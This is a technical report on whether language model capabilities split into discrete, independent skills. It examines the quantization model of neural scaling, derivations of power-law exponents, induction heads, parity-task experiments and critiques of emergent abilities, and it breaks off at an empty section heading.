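# Do language model capabilities decompose into discrete, independent skills?

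## The question and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers measure its progress by its average prediction error and by its performance on particular tasks. Average error falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, but an ability such as adding three-digit numbers can be absent over a huge range of model sizes and then appear over a narrow one. One family of theories explains both patterns by proposing that a model learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that its average error is the sum of the errors caused by the skills it lacks. Whether the capabilities of language models divide this way is an open question.

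Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known theory of discrete skills in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* and drew two consequences from it. If skills are discrete and models learn the most useful ones first, one could forecast a future capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. Understanding a network would also reduce to listing its skills and working out how each one operates. Both consequences become less plausible if skills have no clear boundaries or depend on one another.

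### Prediction error and power laws

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows.

The loss on a single prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, at p = 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at p = 0.01 it is 4.6. These values are in nats. Some authors use base-2 logarithms and count in bits; a nat is about 1.44 bits. Researchers average this loss over a large body of text that the model did not train on, and call the result the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. Even the best possible model would have some loss, because the earlier words of a text don't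 fully determine the next one. The loss above that minimum is the excess loss, which a better model could remove.

Excess loss follows a power law in model size when

L(N) − L∞ ∝ N^(−α_N),

where N is the number of parameters, L∞ is the floor and α_N is the scaling exponent. Multiplying N by a given factor then always shrinks the excess loss by the same proportion, and the curve becomes a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. Similar laws hold for the amount of training data, with exponent α_D, and for the number of training steps, with exponent α_S.

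The exponents are small. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI trained at many sizes on the same text, and got α_N ≈ 0.083 from the six smallest sizes they tested. They left out the seventh, with 6.4 billion parameters, because it did not fit the trend. At that value, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by 5 to 6 per cent, and halving the loss takes a model roughly 4,200 times larger.

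Average loss also hides large differences between tokens. In the Pythia models, most tokens have a loss close to zero, and the mean comes largely from a minority with losses of 5 to 10 bits. An ability that helps on one token in a million could appear suddenly without visibly changing the loss curve.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Its arithmetic example comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, and covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply above chance, GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion. GPT-3 could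 not do sums with four or five digits until it reached 175 billion parameters.

Extrapolating from the smaller models would have missed all of this, and it did mislead people. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM kept that design but beat chance at 540 billion parameters.

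These models are long out of date, and their thresholds were never fixed. The thresholds of GPT-3 and LaMDA differed fivefold on the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower the threshold for an ability. The shape of the curve is still of interest, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that critics attribute even that to all-or-nothing scoring.

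The other classic case concerns a single model over the course of its training, and here researchers could examine the model's internals. An attention head is a component of the network that selects earlier tokens in a text and carries information forward from them. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. This requires two heads in different layers. One marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then finds the token marked as coming after A and copies it.

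Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from more preceding text by subtracting its loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th. This gap was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. When the researchers compared predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter novel from before and after the change, they found that the later model was better at finishing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

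For small models made only of attention layers, the evidence that induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning is strong, because almost all of the gain disappeared when Olsson and colleagues removed the heads. One-layer models, which cannot ordinarily form induction heads, showed the gain only after a change to the architecture made such heads possible. For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational and rests on as few as 15 snapshots of training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) has since analysed the transition mathematically in a modified transformer on a minimal task. Only three of the directions in which the parameters could move accounted for the head's appearance, and the time until it appeared grew with the square of the length of the text.

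The arithmetic and induction-head cases are both called emergence, but they differ. Wei and colleagues found the jump in arithmetic by comparing finished models of different sizes. The induction-head jump happens during training and is about the same size in small and large models. It is also big enough to make a visible bump in the training loss, whereas Olsson and colleagues remark that learning arithmetic would have a microscopic effect on that curve.

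### Three ways to identify a skill

In this report, a skill is a reusable ability or piece of knowledge that lowers a model's prediction error on some inputs. This definition doesn't specify how to identify skills, which researchers have tried to do by testing behaviour, sorting data and looking for mechanisms.

Testing is the most familiar way to identify skills. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 small tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form or naming a country's capital, and counted each skill as learned when accuracy first passed a threshold during training. They don't claim that these tasks are the smallest units of what the model does.

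*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a skill through data, as a unit of behaviour with an associated set of text. Training a model on part of that set must improve its performance on the rest. This definition is broad enough to include writing questions in Spanish and predicting the text of tax-court rulings.

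A mechanism is a part of the network that does a particular job, so removing or altering it changes the network's behaviour. Induction heads are the standard example. In large models, though, even Olsson and colleagues identified them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because working out the mechanism from the parameters was too complicated. Michaud and colleagues define their skills as computational modules, but they also search for them indirectly, by grouping tokens with similar gradients, meaning that training on any of those tokens would push the parameters in a similar direction. The resulting clusters of data stand in for the mechanisms.

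These methods may produce different lists. One example is the word problem "A café sells 36 cups of tea in the morning and 59 in the afternoon. How many does it sell that day?"

A benchmark that grades only the final answer gives a model one score for solving math word problems. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested two parts of that task separately. They asked models to turn the story into an expression such as 36 + 59 without computing it, and to compute the expression without seeing the story. When Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, they were consistently better at setting up the expression than at computing it. Writing out steps raised accuracy on the computation by an average of 58.7 percentage points across four of the models, compared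 with 6.7 points for setting up the problem with letters in place of numbers. A model can evidently be good at one part and poor at the other, and a score for the final answer alone doesn't show which part it is poor at.

Chen and colleagues divided arithmetic differently. In their experiment with three-digit sums, they treated each digit of the answer as a separate skill with its own training examples. Divided this way, the café problem would involve two skills, getting the 5 and getting the 9, and understanding the story would not count as one. They also found that a model reached a given loss on the ones digit in 32 per cent fewer training steps when half of its examples concerned the tens digit, even though the ones digit can be worked out without it.

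The divisions inside the network are different again. Cheng and colleagues traced simple word problems through Llama-3 8B and found that the operation (add or subtract) reaches the position where the answer will appear at around layers 13 and 14, the two numbers arrive at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation begins at layer 18. When they copied the internal state for "x − y" into a problem whose answer was 5 + 3, the model calculated 5 − 3 instead. Some components may be much smaller than these steps. A blogger's review of Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes one that responds to a number ending in 6 together with a number ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. It is active when the model adds 36 + 59, works out the year of a citation, or fills in a spreadsheet.

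Sums, citations and spreadsheets could well be three separate skills on a list based on data, but have a part in common on a list based on mechanism. Whether skills are independent can therefore depend on the list, and a result about test scores does not necessarily apply to what happens inside the network.

### The rival pictures

Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark hold that there are many separate skills. They call each one a quantum (plural quanta), an indivisible unit that a model has either learned or not. Their theory is the main example of an additive skill model, in which the total loss is the sum of one contribution per skill. Each newly learned skill produces a small drop in the loss, and many small drops at different scales look like a smooth curve.

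Chen and colleagues agree that skills can be counted, but they argue that learning one can make another easier to learn. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that models learn simpler skills before the harder ones that build on them, and that this order is much the same from one model to another.

Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal emphasize combinations of skills in their 2023 theory. They argue that a piece of text typically requires several skills at once, and that as a model's loss falls, it improves at both individual skills and combinations of them. A model could therefore become competent at a combination without being trained on it separately.

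Factor analysis comes from the study of human intelligence tests. Researchers who apply it to language models give many models many tests, look at which scores rise and fall together, and explain the pattern by a few broad abilities that each model has to different degrees. On this view, a long list of skills is mostly a list of different tests of the same few abilities.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan derive the power law without discrete units. They assume that a network approximates a smooth function more closely as parameters are added, and that the rate of improvement depends on the number of dimensions along which the data vary. With more dimensions, the error falls more slowly. Michaud and colleagues concede that some kind of smooth process might be the simpler explanation of how language models improve.

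### What the additive skill model assumes

The pictures overlap in places. One can add dependencies to a list of quanta and keep much of the rest, but in the last two pictures the list is the wrong starting point. The disagreement is easiest to examine through the four assumptions Michaud and colleagues use to get from a list of skills to a smooth loss curve.

- Learning is all or nothing. A model has a skill or lacks it, with no partly learned state in between. Michaud and colleagues thought that this, applied to everything a model learns, was probably their riskiest assumption.

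- Each prediction depends on at most one skill. The literature calls such predictions monogenic, after traits that a single gene controls, and calls predictions that draw on several skills polygenic. The assumption allows the loss to be split into one share per skill, with the size of the share set by the skill's use frequency, the fraction of predictions on which it helps. In the Pythia models, however, the loss on most tokens improved at several different scales, which suggests that most predictions in real text are polygenic.

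- No skill has prerequisites. Usefulness alone decides what a model learns next, so that a rare skill waits its turn because it is rare and never because something else has to come first. Michaud and colleagues allowed that a dependency graph, with an arrow from each prerequisite to the skills that build on it, might describe the situation better.

- The list is fixed and its entries cost the same. Models of every size work through one list, and each skill takes up as many parameters, and needs as many examples, as any other. A larger model then gets further down the list and keeps everything that a smaller one had. Michaud and colleagues raised the possibility that scaling instead changes what networks learn from top to bottom.

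## How the additive skill model produces smooth scaling laws

The derivation uses each of the four assumptions at a particular step, and the power law depends on some of them more than on others. Michaud and colleagues start from three informal hypotheses: a model's loss depends only on which quanta it has learned, a well-trained network learns the most useful quanta first, and the frequencies with which quanta are used follow a power law. They call the list of quanta, ordered by usefulness, the Q Sequence.

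### From a list of skills to a power law

Number the skills from the most used to the least used. The hypothesis about frequencies gives the k-th skill the use frequency

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over every k, which makes the frequencies add up to one. A large α concentrates use in the first few skills, and an α close to zero spreads it over an enormous list.

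Now suppose that predictions which rely on a given skill have an average loss of b before the model learns the skill and a afterwards, with the same a and b for every skill. A model that has learned the first n skills then has a loss of

L_n = a(p_1 + … + p_n) + b(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The excess over a is (b − a) multiplied by the total use frequency of the skills that the model still lacks. Replacing that sum with an integral gives

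L_n − a ≈ (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α ζ(α+1)),

which is a power law in the number of learned skills.

The derivation uses all four assumptions. Each skill is either fully learned or not learned at all, so it has only two possible loss values, a and b. Because each prediction depends on one skill, the predictions fall into separate groups whose losses add up. Skills have no prerequisites, so models learn them in order of usefulness, and a model with n skills has the n most used ones. Because the list of skills is fixed, each p_k stays the same as the model grows.

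The loss can still follow a power law, exactly or approximately, when a and b differ between skills. Michaud and colleagues also considered a model that guesses tokens according to their frequency until it learns the relevant skill. The loss on rare skills then starts out higher, and if learning brings it to zero, the formula gains an extra term proportional to n^(−α) ln n but stays close to a power law when n is large. If learning a skill instead multiplies the probability of the correct token by a constant, every skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, and the power law is exact.

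If α = 0.5, the most used skill is needed for 38 per cent of predictions and the next for 14 per cent. A model with the first 100 skills lacks the one it needs on 7.6 per cent of predictions, and a model with the first 400 lacks it on 3.8 per cent, so learning four times as many skills halves the excess loss. Skill number 101 is needed for only about 0.04 per cent of predictions. Learning it removes about half a per cent of the remaining excess loss, which is too little to see on a loss curve.

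### What more parameters, data and training buy

In this theory, a bigger network does better because it has room for more skills. If every skill takes up C parameters, a network with N parameters can hold about N/C skills. Substituting N/C for n makes the excess loss proportional to N^(−α), so α_N = α. This assumes that all skills take up the same number of parameters and that only capacity limits the network.

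For data, Michaud and colleagues assume that a network learns a skill once the training set contains some threshold number of examples that use it, τ. A set of D examples contains about D·p_k that use skill k. The last skill to make it is therefore the one for which D·p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), the number of skills grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls with exponent

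α_D = α/(α+1).

The argument for training steps applies when a network sees each example only once. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is used, and the first skill takes T steps, the n-th takes T·n^(α+1), which also gives α_S = α/(α+1). Michaud and colleagues offered this as a possible mechanism, reasoning that rarer skills produce weaker gradients and so would take proportionally longer to learn.

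With α = 0.5, the parameter exponent is 1/2 and the data exponent is 1/3, so halving the excess loss takes four times the parameters or eight times the data. The data requirement is larger because skill 400 is eight times rarer than skill 100 and needs eight times as much text to appear as often. In this theory, the factor by which data must grow to halve the excess loss is twice the factor for parameters, whatever the value of α.

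The exponent α measured on the Pythia models is 0.083, which means that halving the loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters (2^(1/0.083)). In this theory, the larger model must learn 4,200 times as many skills, which takes about 8,500 times as much data. If the list of skills is endless, a model with the million most used skills would still lack the one it needs on about 30 per cent of predictions. Nearly all the remaining improvement would come from skills that each reduce the loss very little.

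The exponent of 0.083 describes how the whole mean loss fell, including any part that no model could remove, whereas the theory describes only the excess loss above that part. If half of the measured loss were irreducible, an exponent of about 0.17 for the excess would fit the same slope, and halving the excess would take about 65 times as many parameters.

The equations also apply to individual skills. A skill that helps on one prediction in a million should appear when the training set reaches a million times τ examples, which is why Michaud and colleagues thought forecasting might be possible. Performance on a whole task should jump if the task relies on a single skill, or on several that are close together in the Q Sequence, and rise gradually if its skills are spread widely along the sequence. A gradual curve on a benchmark is therefore compatible with discrete skills, which makes the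 theory harder to refute from benchmark scores.

### An earlier version with a learner that only memorizes

Two years before the Quantization Model, Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had already derived the data exponent. Marcus Hutter, then at DeepMind, wanted the simplest learner that could produce the power laws that other researchers had measured. His learner sees items that each have one feature, such as a word, and a label that depends only on the feature. It stores every pair it has seen. When a feature comes up again, it recalls the label, and it makes an error only when the feature is new. After n examples the expected error is

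Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^n,

because the learner must have missed feature k in all n examples and then meet it in the test. If the frequencies follow p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1)), the error falls as n^(−α/(α+1)). This is the data exponent of the Quantization Model in the special case where one example is enough to learn a skill.

In Hutter's model, how fast the error falls depends on the feature frequencies. If there are only m equally common features, the error falls roughly as e^(−n/m), far faster than any power law. If the frequencies fall exponentially, the error falls as 1/n. Only a long tail of ever rarer features gives the small exponents that researchers find in practice. Hutter also assumed infinitely many features because standard theory for models with a fixed number of parameters gives errors that fall as 1/n or 1/√n, and he took the much slower decline in real networks as a sign that the data contain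 unlimited complexity. His toy model leaves out how error depends on network size, which he deliberately treated as a separate question.

If a learner needs only one example of each skill, its learning curve also depends on chance. Hutter calculated that the noise in his learning curves grows relative to the signal as n increases, so one would have to average many runs to get a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues reduce this problem by requiring many examples per skill. The arithmetic isn't specific to neural networks. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) contains the same two results for a learner that masters situations as it encounters them. The learning curve is exponential when the situations are equally common and a power law when their frequencies follow a power law.

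### A task built to fit the assumptions

To test whether real networks could behave this way, Michaud and colleagues trained them on a task called multitask sparse parity. In a single sparse parity task, the network receives a string of random ones and zeros and must report whether the number of ones in a few fixed positions is odd or even. The network isn't told which positions matter. If it has found only two of three relevant positions, it can do no better than guess, because flipping the third bit flips the answer.

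The researchers combined 500 of these tasks into one dataset. Each input had 500 control bits, exactly one of which was on to indicate the task, followed by 100 random bits, three of which mattered for that task. The k-th task appeared with frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), so α = 0.4. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons (the computing units between input and output) for 200,000 steps, using 20,000 fresh examples per step. To study the effect of data separately, they trained a large enough network repeatedly on fixed sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and recorded its performance when its test loss was lowest.

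The loss on each task stayed flat for a while and then dropped, with the drops coming roughly in order of task frequency. Larger networks and larger datasets solved more of the tasks, and each task had an approximate scale below which networks failed at it. The loss averaged over all 500 tasks fell smoothly and looked like a power law in parameters, data and steps.

The dataset guarantees several of the model's assumptions by design. Every input belongs to one task, no task builds on another, all tasks are equally hard, and the number of tasks is fixed at 500. Michaud and colleagues did not build in the abrupt learning or the order in which the network learns the tasks, which is notable because all the tasks share one hidden layer. But parity is an extreme case because a partial solution does not improve predictions at all, whereas most knowledge that helps predict text is probably useful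 even when incomplete.

The measured exponents did not quite match the theory. With α = 0.4, the predicted exponent for training steps was 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues found that the time to learn a task was proportional to p_k^(−0.81) instead of p_k^(−1), so rare tasks took less time than expected. This explains only part of the gap, since on its own it would raise the exponent to 0.35. When they varied α, the parameter exponent was below α for small values and above it for large ones. They suspected that a network's size affects how well it trains as well as how much it can hold. For small α, the data exponent was also much higher than predicted, probably because they stopped training at the lowest test loss, before some tasks had been learned. When they included the tasks learned later in training, the number of learned tasks grew with the dataset about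 as predicted.

### Whether use frequencies really follow a power law

Michaud and colleagues chose the skill frequencies in the parity experiment, but for language they had to estimate them, using the gradient clusters described earlier as stand-ins for skills. They clustered 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, ranked the clusters by size, and measured how quickly size declined with rank. If α is 0.083, cluster size should be proportional to rank to the power −1.083. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, they measured an exponent of about −1.24.

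They considered this roughly compatible with their theory because they put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. However, that uncertainty is larger than α itself. A power of −1.24 corresponds to an α of 0.24, at which halving the excess loss would take 18 times the parameters, compared with 4,200 times at an α of 0.083. When they ran the method on a network trained on the parity tasks, where the correct answer was −1.4, it returned about −1.1. The clusters are consistent with a long tail of increasingly rare skills, but they can't establish the exponent. For language, the main support for the power-law hypothesis is still that it leads to loss curves of the right shape.

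### Skills that grow gradually

In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) replace the all-or-nothing switch with an equation for how each skill grows during training. They represent each skill as a fixed function. For the parity tasks, the function for task k equals the correct answer, +1 or −1, when the input belongs to task k, and zero otherwise. The model's output is a weighted sum of these functions, and each weight is the product of two adjustable numbers. The skill functions are given in advance, so training only has to bring each product up to its target value.

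Using two numbers instead of one imitates a network with two layers. The push that training gives to either number is proportional to the other, so when both are tiny, neither moves much. As they grow they speed each other up, until the product approaches its target and the error that drives learning disappears. If r_k is the strength of skill k as a fraction of its target, this gives

r_k(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r_k(0) − 1) · e^(−c·p_k·t)),

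where t is training time and c is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the target. The curve is S-shaped, with a long flat start.

Time and frequency appear in this formula only as the product p_k·t, so if all skills start at the same strength, they all follow the same curve, the rarer ones more slowly. Michaud and colleagues had to assume that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, but in this model that results from gradient descent. The total loss falls with the same exponents as before, α for parameters and α/(α+1) for data and for training time. Nam and colleagues add an exponent for total compute (parameters multiplied by training time), which is α/(α+2) when parameters and training time are optimally balanced. With α = 0.5, halving the excess loss then takes 32 times the compute, with four times the parameters and eight times the training time.

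The exponent for training time doesn't depend on the S shape of the learning curve. Any curve gives the same exponent if every skill follows it at a speed proportional to the skill's frequency and the error falls fast enough. For example, if each skill had only one adjustable parameter, it would be learned gradually from the first step, but the total loss would still fall as t^(−α/(α+1)). A smooth power law in the average loss is therefore not evidence that the underlying skills are discrete, since it is equally compatible with skills that improve gradually.

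Nam and colleagues then compared their equations with a real two-layer network, 1,000 neurons wide, on five parity tasks with α = 0.6. A real network has to find the relevant bits, which their model is given, so they measured the effect of this on a network trained on one task. It slowed learning by a factor of 22, and the task needed about 800 examples and occupied about four hidden neurons. With only these corrections, their model predicted fairly well when each of the five tasks would emerge as they increased training time, data or width. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, also learned five parity tasks at times proportional to k^(α+1).

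The real network differed from the additive skill model in three ways. It took longer to finish learning each task, because several neurons contributed to the task and some learned more slowly than others. It learned more abruptly as data increased, perhaps because it treated the first few examples of a rare task as noise. And when neurons were scarce, it sometimes used them for a rare task before a common one, which violates the strict order in the Q Sequence.

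Nam and colleagues simulated a finite list of 50,000 skills with α = 0.1 and found that the loss fell faster than the predicted power law. With so small an α, the skills beyond number 50,000 in an endless list would account for about a third of all use, so leaving them out changes the loss substantially. The α measured on Pythia is similar, at 0.083, so if language models do learn from a finite list, either the list is extraordinarily long or the measured exponent overstates the true one. The finite list probably also explains some of the mismatch in the experiment with only 500 parity tasks.

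### Why shared weights might still allow separate learning

In the model of Nam and colleagues, skills can't interfere with one another because their functions never overlap. In a real network, tasks share neurons, so an adjustment that helps with one task can disturb another. Yet in the parity experiments, the network learned each task almost as if it had been trained on that task alone.

Nam and colleagues argue that the power law in use frequencies would make skills behave independently, even though nothing in the network keeps them apart. A frequent skill produces a stronger training signal than a rare one, so the parameters useful for it change much faster. Each skill also improves very slowly at first, so the network has hardly begun to learn the rare skill by the time it has mastered the frequent one. The error on the frequent skill is then close to zero and stops affecting the parameters.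 The network can then learn the next skill in the same way, which has fewer examples and takes longer to learn. Nam and colleagues call this stage-like training.

The scaling law also follows from these stages. When a network moves from skill k to the next one, the excess loss falls by a fraction of about α/k, and the elapsed training time grows by a fraction of about (α+1)/k. Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the exponent α/(α+1) again.

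The argument has a weakness, however, because neighbouring skills must overlap far enough down the list. As a share of a skill's total learning time, the gap between skill k and the next shrinks in proportion to 1/k, while the time the skill takes to grow from 5 to 95 per cent of full strength stays fixed. Lowering the initial strength lengthens the flat start and moves the overlap further down the list, but only slowly. According to the equations of Nam and colleagues, with α = 0.6, the hundredth skill would finish before the next one began only if its initial strength were more than 150 orders of magnitude below its final strength. Strict stages are therefore plausible for the first few skills, or for skills with very different frequencies, but not for neighbours in a long list. Nam and colleagues describe the extension to real networks as speculation, and their direct comparisons involved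 five skills.

Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a related case in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. A two-layer network learns a sum of many functions from random examples, using each example once. Each function depends on the input along a single direction, the directions are orthogonal, and the p-th function has a strength proportional to p^(−β). Learning the p-th function removes squared error proportional to p^(−2β), which takes the place of the use frequency, so α = 2β − 1.

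Every input here involves all the functions at once, whereas Michaud and colleagues assumed that each prediction depends on a single skill. The total error is still a sum of one part per function, because the directions are at right angles and the error is squared, so the cross terms average out to zero. An additive loss therefore doesn't always require single-skill predictions. But language models train on cross-entropy, where this cancellation doesn't automatically hold.

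Ren and colleagues prove that the neurons in this network mostly don't interfere with one another, even though several may start to turn toward the same direction. All neurons begin with very small weights, so at first they barely affect one another's training signal. Once one neuron has matched a function, the error from that function vanishes and no longer pulls other neurons toward the same direction. The order in which the functions are learned depends on their strength and on chance, because a neuron that starts closer to a function's direction aligns with it sooner.

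Ren and colleagues can separate the learning times of neighbouring functions because of the shape of the learning curve. They choose functions that give a randomly oriented neuron almost no signal about which way to turn. The neuron's alignment then grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which is slower than exponential growth at the beginning and much faster at the end. Almost all the learning time is spent on the flat stretch before the jump, and the jump takes up a smaller share of that time as the number of input dimensions increases. With enough dimensions, even adjacent functions in a long list have distinct learning times.

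To guarantee that the network learns every function, the theorem requires the number of input dimensions to be at least on the order of the 24th power of the number of functions, or roughly 10^24 dimensions for ten functions. A smooth total loss seems to require far fewer, because a simulation with 1,024 functions and 2,048 dimensions also produced one. The slope of that loss against compute was close to the predicted 1/3, but a little steeper because the number of functions was finite.

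The scaling exponents partly agree with the Quantization Model. The exponent for network width is α, and the exponent for data is α/(α+1) if the learning rate suits the amount of data. With a fixed learning rate, however, the time to learn a function is inversely proportional to its strength, not to the amount of error it removes. The exponent for training time, α_S, is then 2α/(α+1), twice the value Michaud and colleagues predicted. This doubling comes from how long each skill takes to learn and requires no change to the list of skills.

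| What increases | Exponent of the excess loss | Increase that halves it at α = 0.5 | Derived by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | 4 times | Michaud and colleagues; Nam and colleagues; Ren and colleagues (for width) |
| Data | α/(α+1) | 8 times | Hutter; Michaud and colleagues; Nam and colleagues; Ren and colleagues |
| Training steps, learning time proportional to 1/p_k | α/(α+1) | 8 times | Michaud and colleagues; Nam and colleagues |
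| Training steps at a fixed learning rate, strengths proportional to p^(−β) | 2α/(α+1) | 2.8 times | Ren and colleagues |
| Compute (parameters × training time) | α/(α+2) | 32 times | Nam and colleagues |

### What the derivation leaves out

Michaud and colleagues also acknowledged a problem with their treatment of resources. In their theory, parameters, data and training steps each set a separate limit on the number of skills a network learns, and the lowest limit applies, so extra data doesn't help a network that has no capacity left. In practice, researchers can compensate for a smaller network with more data, and larger networks learn more from the same examples. The parity experiments showed a possible sign of this, since the parameter exponent deviated from α even on a task designed to suit the theory. The relation α_D = α/(α+1) depends on the limits being separate, and a later section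 compares it with published scaling studies.

They also pointed out that some of the sudden drops they saw in the loss on individual tokens might be noise, because they had only one trained model of each size. Training several from different random starting points and averaging the results would show whether a drop always comes at the same scale or whether the average declines smoothly.

The derivation uses a single threshold τ for every skill, which makes forecasting harder. The figure of 800 examples that Nam and colleagues found applies to one kind of parity task, with three relevant bits out of 32, and there is no reason for other skills to need the same number. Suppose that recalling the capital of a small country and multiplying two three-digit numbers each help on one token in ten million. By the theory, both abilities should appear at the same scale. If multiplication is harder to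 learn, it should appear later, but we can't work out how much later from frequency of use alone.

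## Whether each skill is all or nothing

If every prediction depended on one skill, which a model either had or lacked, a model's losses on individual tokens would fall into two groups, low for tokens whose skill it had learned and high for the rest. As models got larger, some tokens would move from the high group to the low one, each only once. Michaud and colleagues looked at how losses on individual tokens change with scale in the Pythia models, and most tokens didn't behave this way.

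### Losses on individual tokens

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" measures the loss of seven Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on each of about 10 million tokens that the models had not trained on. Larger models had a loss near zero on more tokens, but the distribution of losses had no second peak. The loss improved at several model sizes on most tokens and dropped at a single size on a few, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on one all-or-nothing skill.

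The missing second peak rules out only the simplest version of the theory. If the loss before and after learning differs from skill to skill, the two groups blur together. Alternatively, a token that draws on several skills can have several intermediate losses. Michaud and colleagues chose the explanation based on several skills, but they pointed out that sorting tokens into monogenic and polygenic ones assumes discrete skills. A token's loss could follow the same gradual curve whether many small skills switched on one after another or one ability slowly improved. This ambiguity is why they considered discreteness such a risky assumption, especially as gradual improvement seems typical of language models.

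The tokens with one sharp drop seem to be better evidence, but there were only seven model sizes, each on average about 2.6 times larger than the one before. An ability that developed steadily while the model doubled in size could therefore look like a jump. Some of the drops could also be noise, because there was only one training run per size. Suppose there were no skills, and each model's loss on a token was high or low with equal probability. Six of the 128 possible patterns across seven models consist of a single drop from high to low, so about 470,000 of the 10 million tokens would seem to show sudden learning. Real losses are not this random, but some of the sharpest curves among 10 million will still be sharp by chance.

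Several training runs at each model size would help, but their average could instead make an all-or-nothing skill look gradual. If three of ten runs fully acquire the skill at one size and six of ten at the next, the average rises gradually even though no run acquires it partially. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists discontinuities that remain under continuous metrics, including results that cluster around two values across random starting points. Testing whether a skill is all or nothing therefore requires the spread of results across runs as well as the average.

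### Jumps created by the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that most reported cases of emergence came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the share of fully correct answers from 3 to 33 to 77 per cent, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. At p = 0.3, only about one answer in 400 would be fully correct, so the model would probably score zero on a 100-question test. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors are not really independent and used the formula as an approximation.

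"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then publicly available, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. Performance improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest models got more answers exactly right than chance would predict.

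The pattern was similar on BIG-Bench, where more than 92 per cent of the abilities that earlier work had marked as emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules. Exact match gives credit only for an answer identical to the target, and multiple-choice grade gives full marks if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

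These results show that a jump in a test score is weak evidence for a jump in what the model has learned, but not that the probability of a correct token always rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed it did because average loss falls smoothly, but the additive skill model also predicts a smooth average. Their GPT-3 curves had only four points, and the largest model was 26 times the size of the next, so a sudden change between them could have been missed. Their argument is mainly about predictability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that it doesn't imply researchers should stop using strict metrics, and someone who needs a correct sum needs all of its digits.

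Later studies used continuous metrics and still found thresholds. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice knowledge tests in English and Chinese. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all improved markedly once the training loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports discontinuities in continuous measurements of a model's internals. A threshold on an exam is weaker evidence that a skill is all or nothing than an abrupt switch would be, because it only marks where improvement begins. A skill that follows the S-shaped curve of Nam and colleagues would also start flat and then improve gradually.

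### Sudden learning that the average hides

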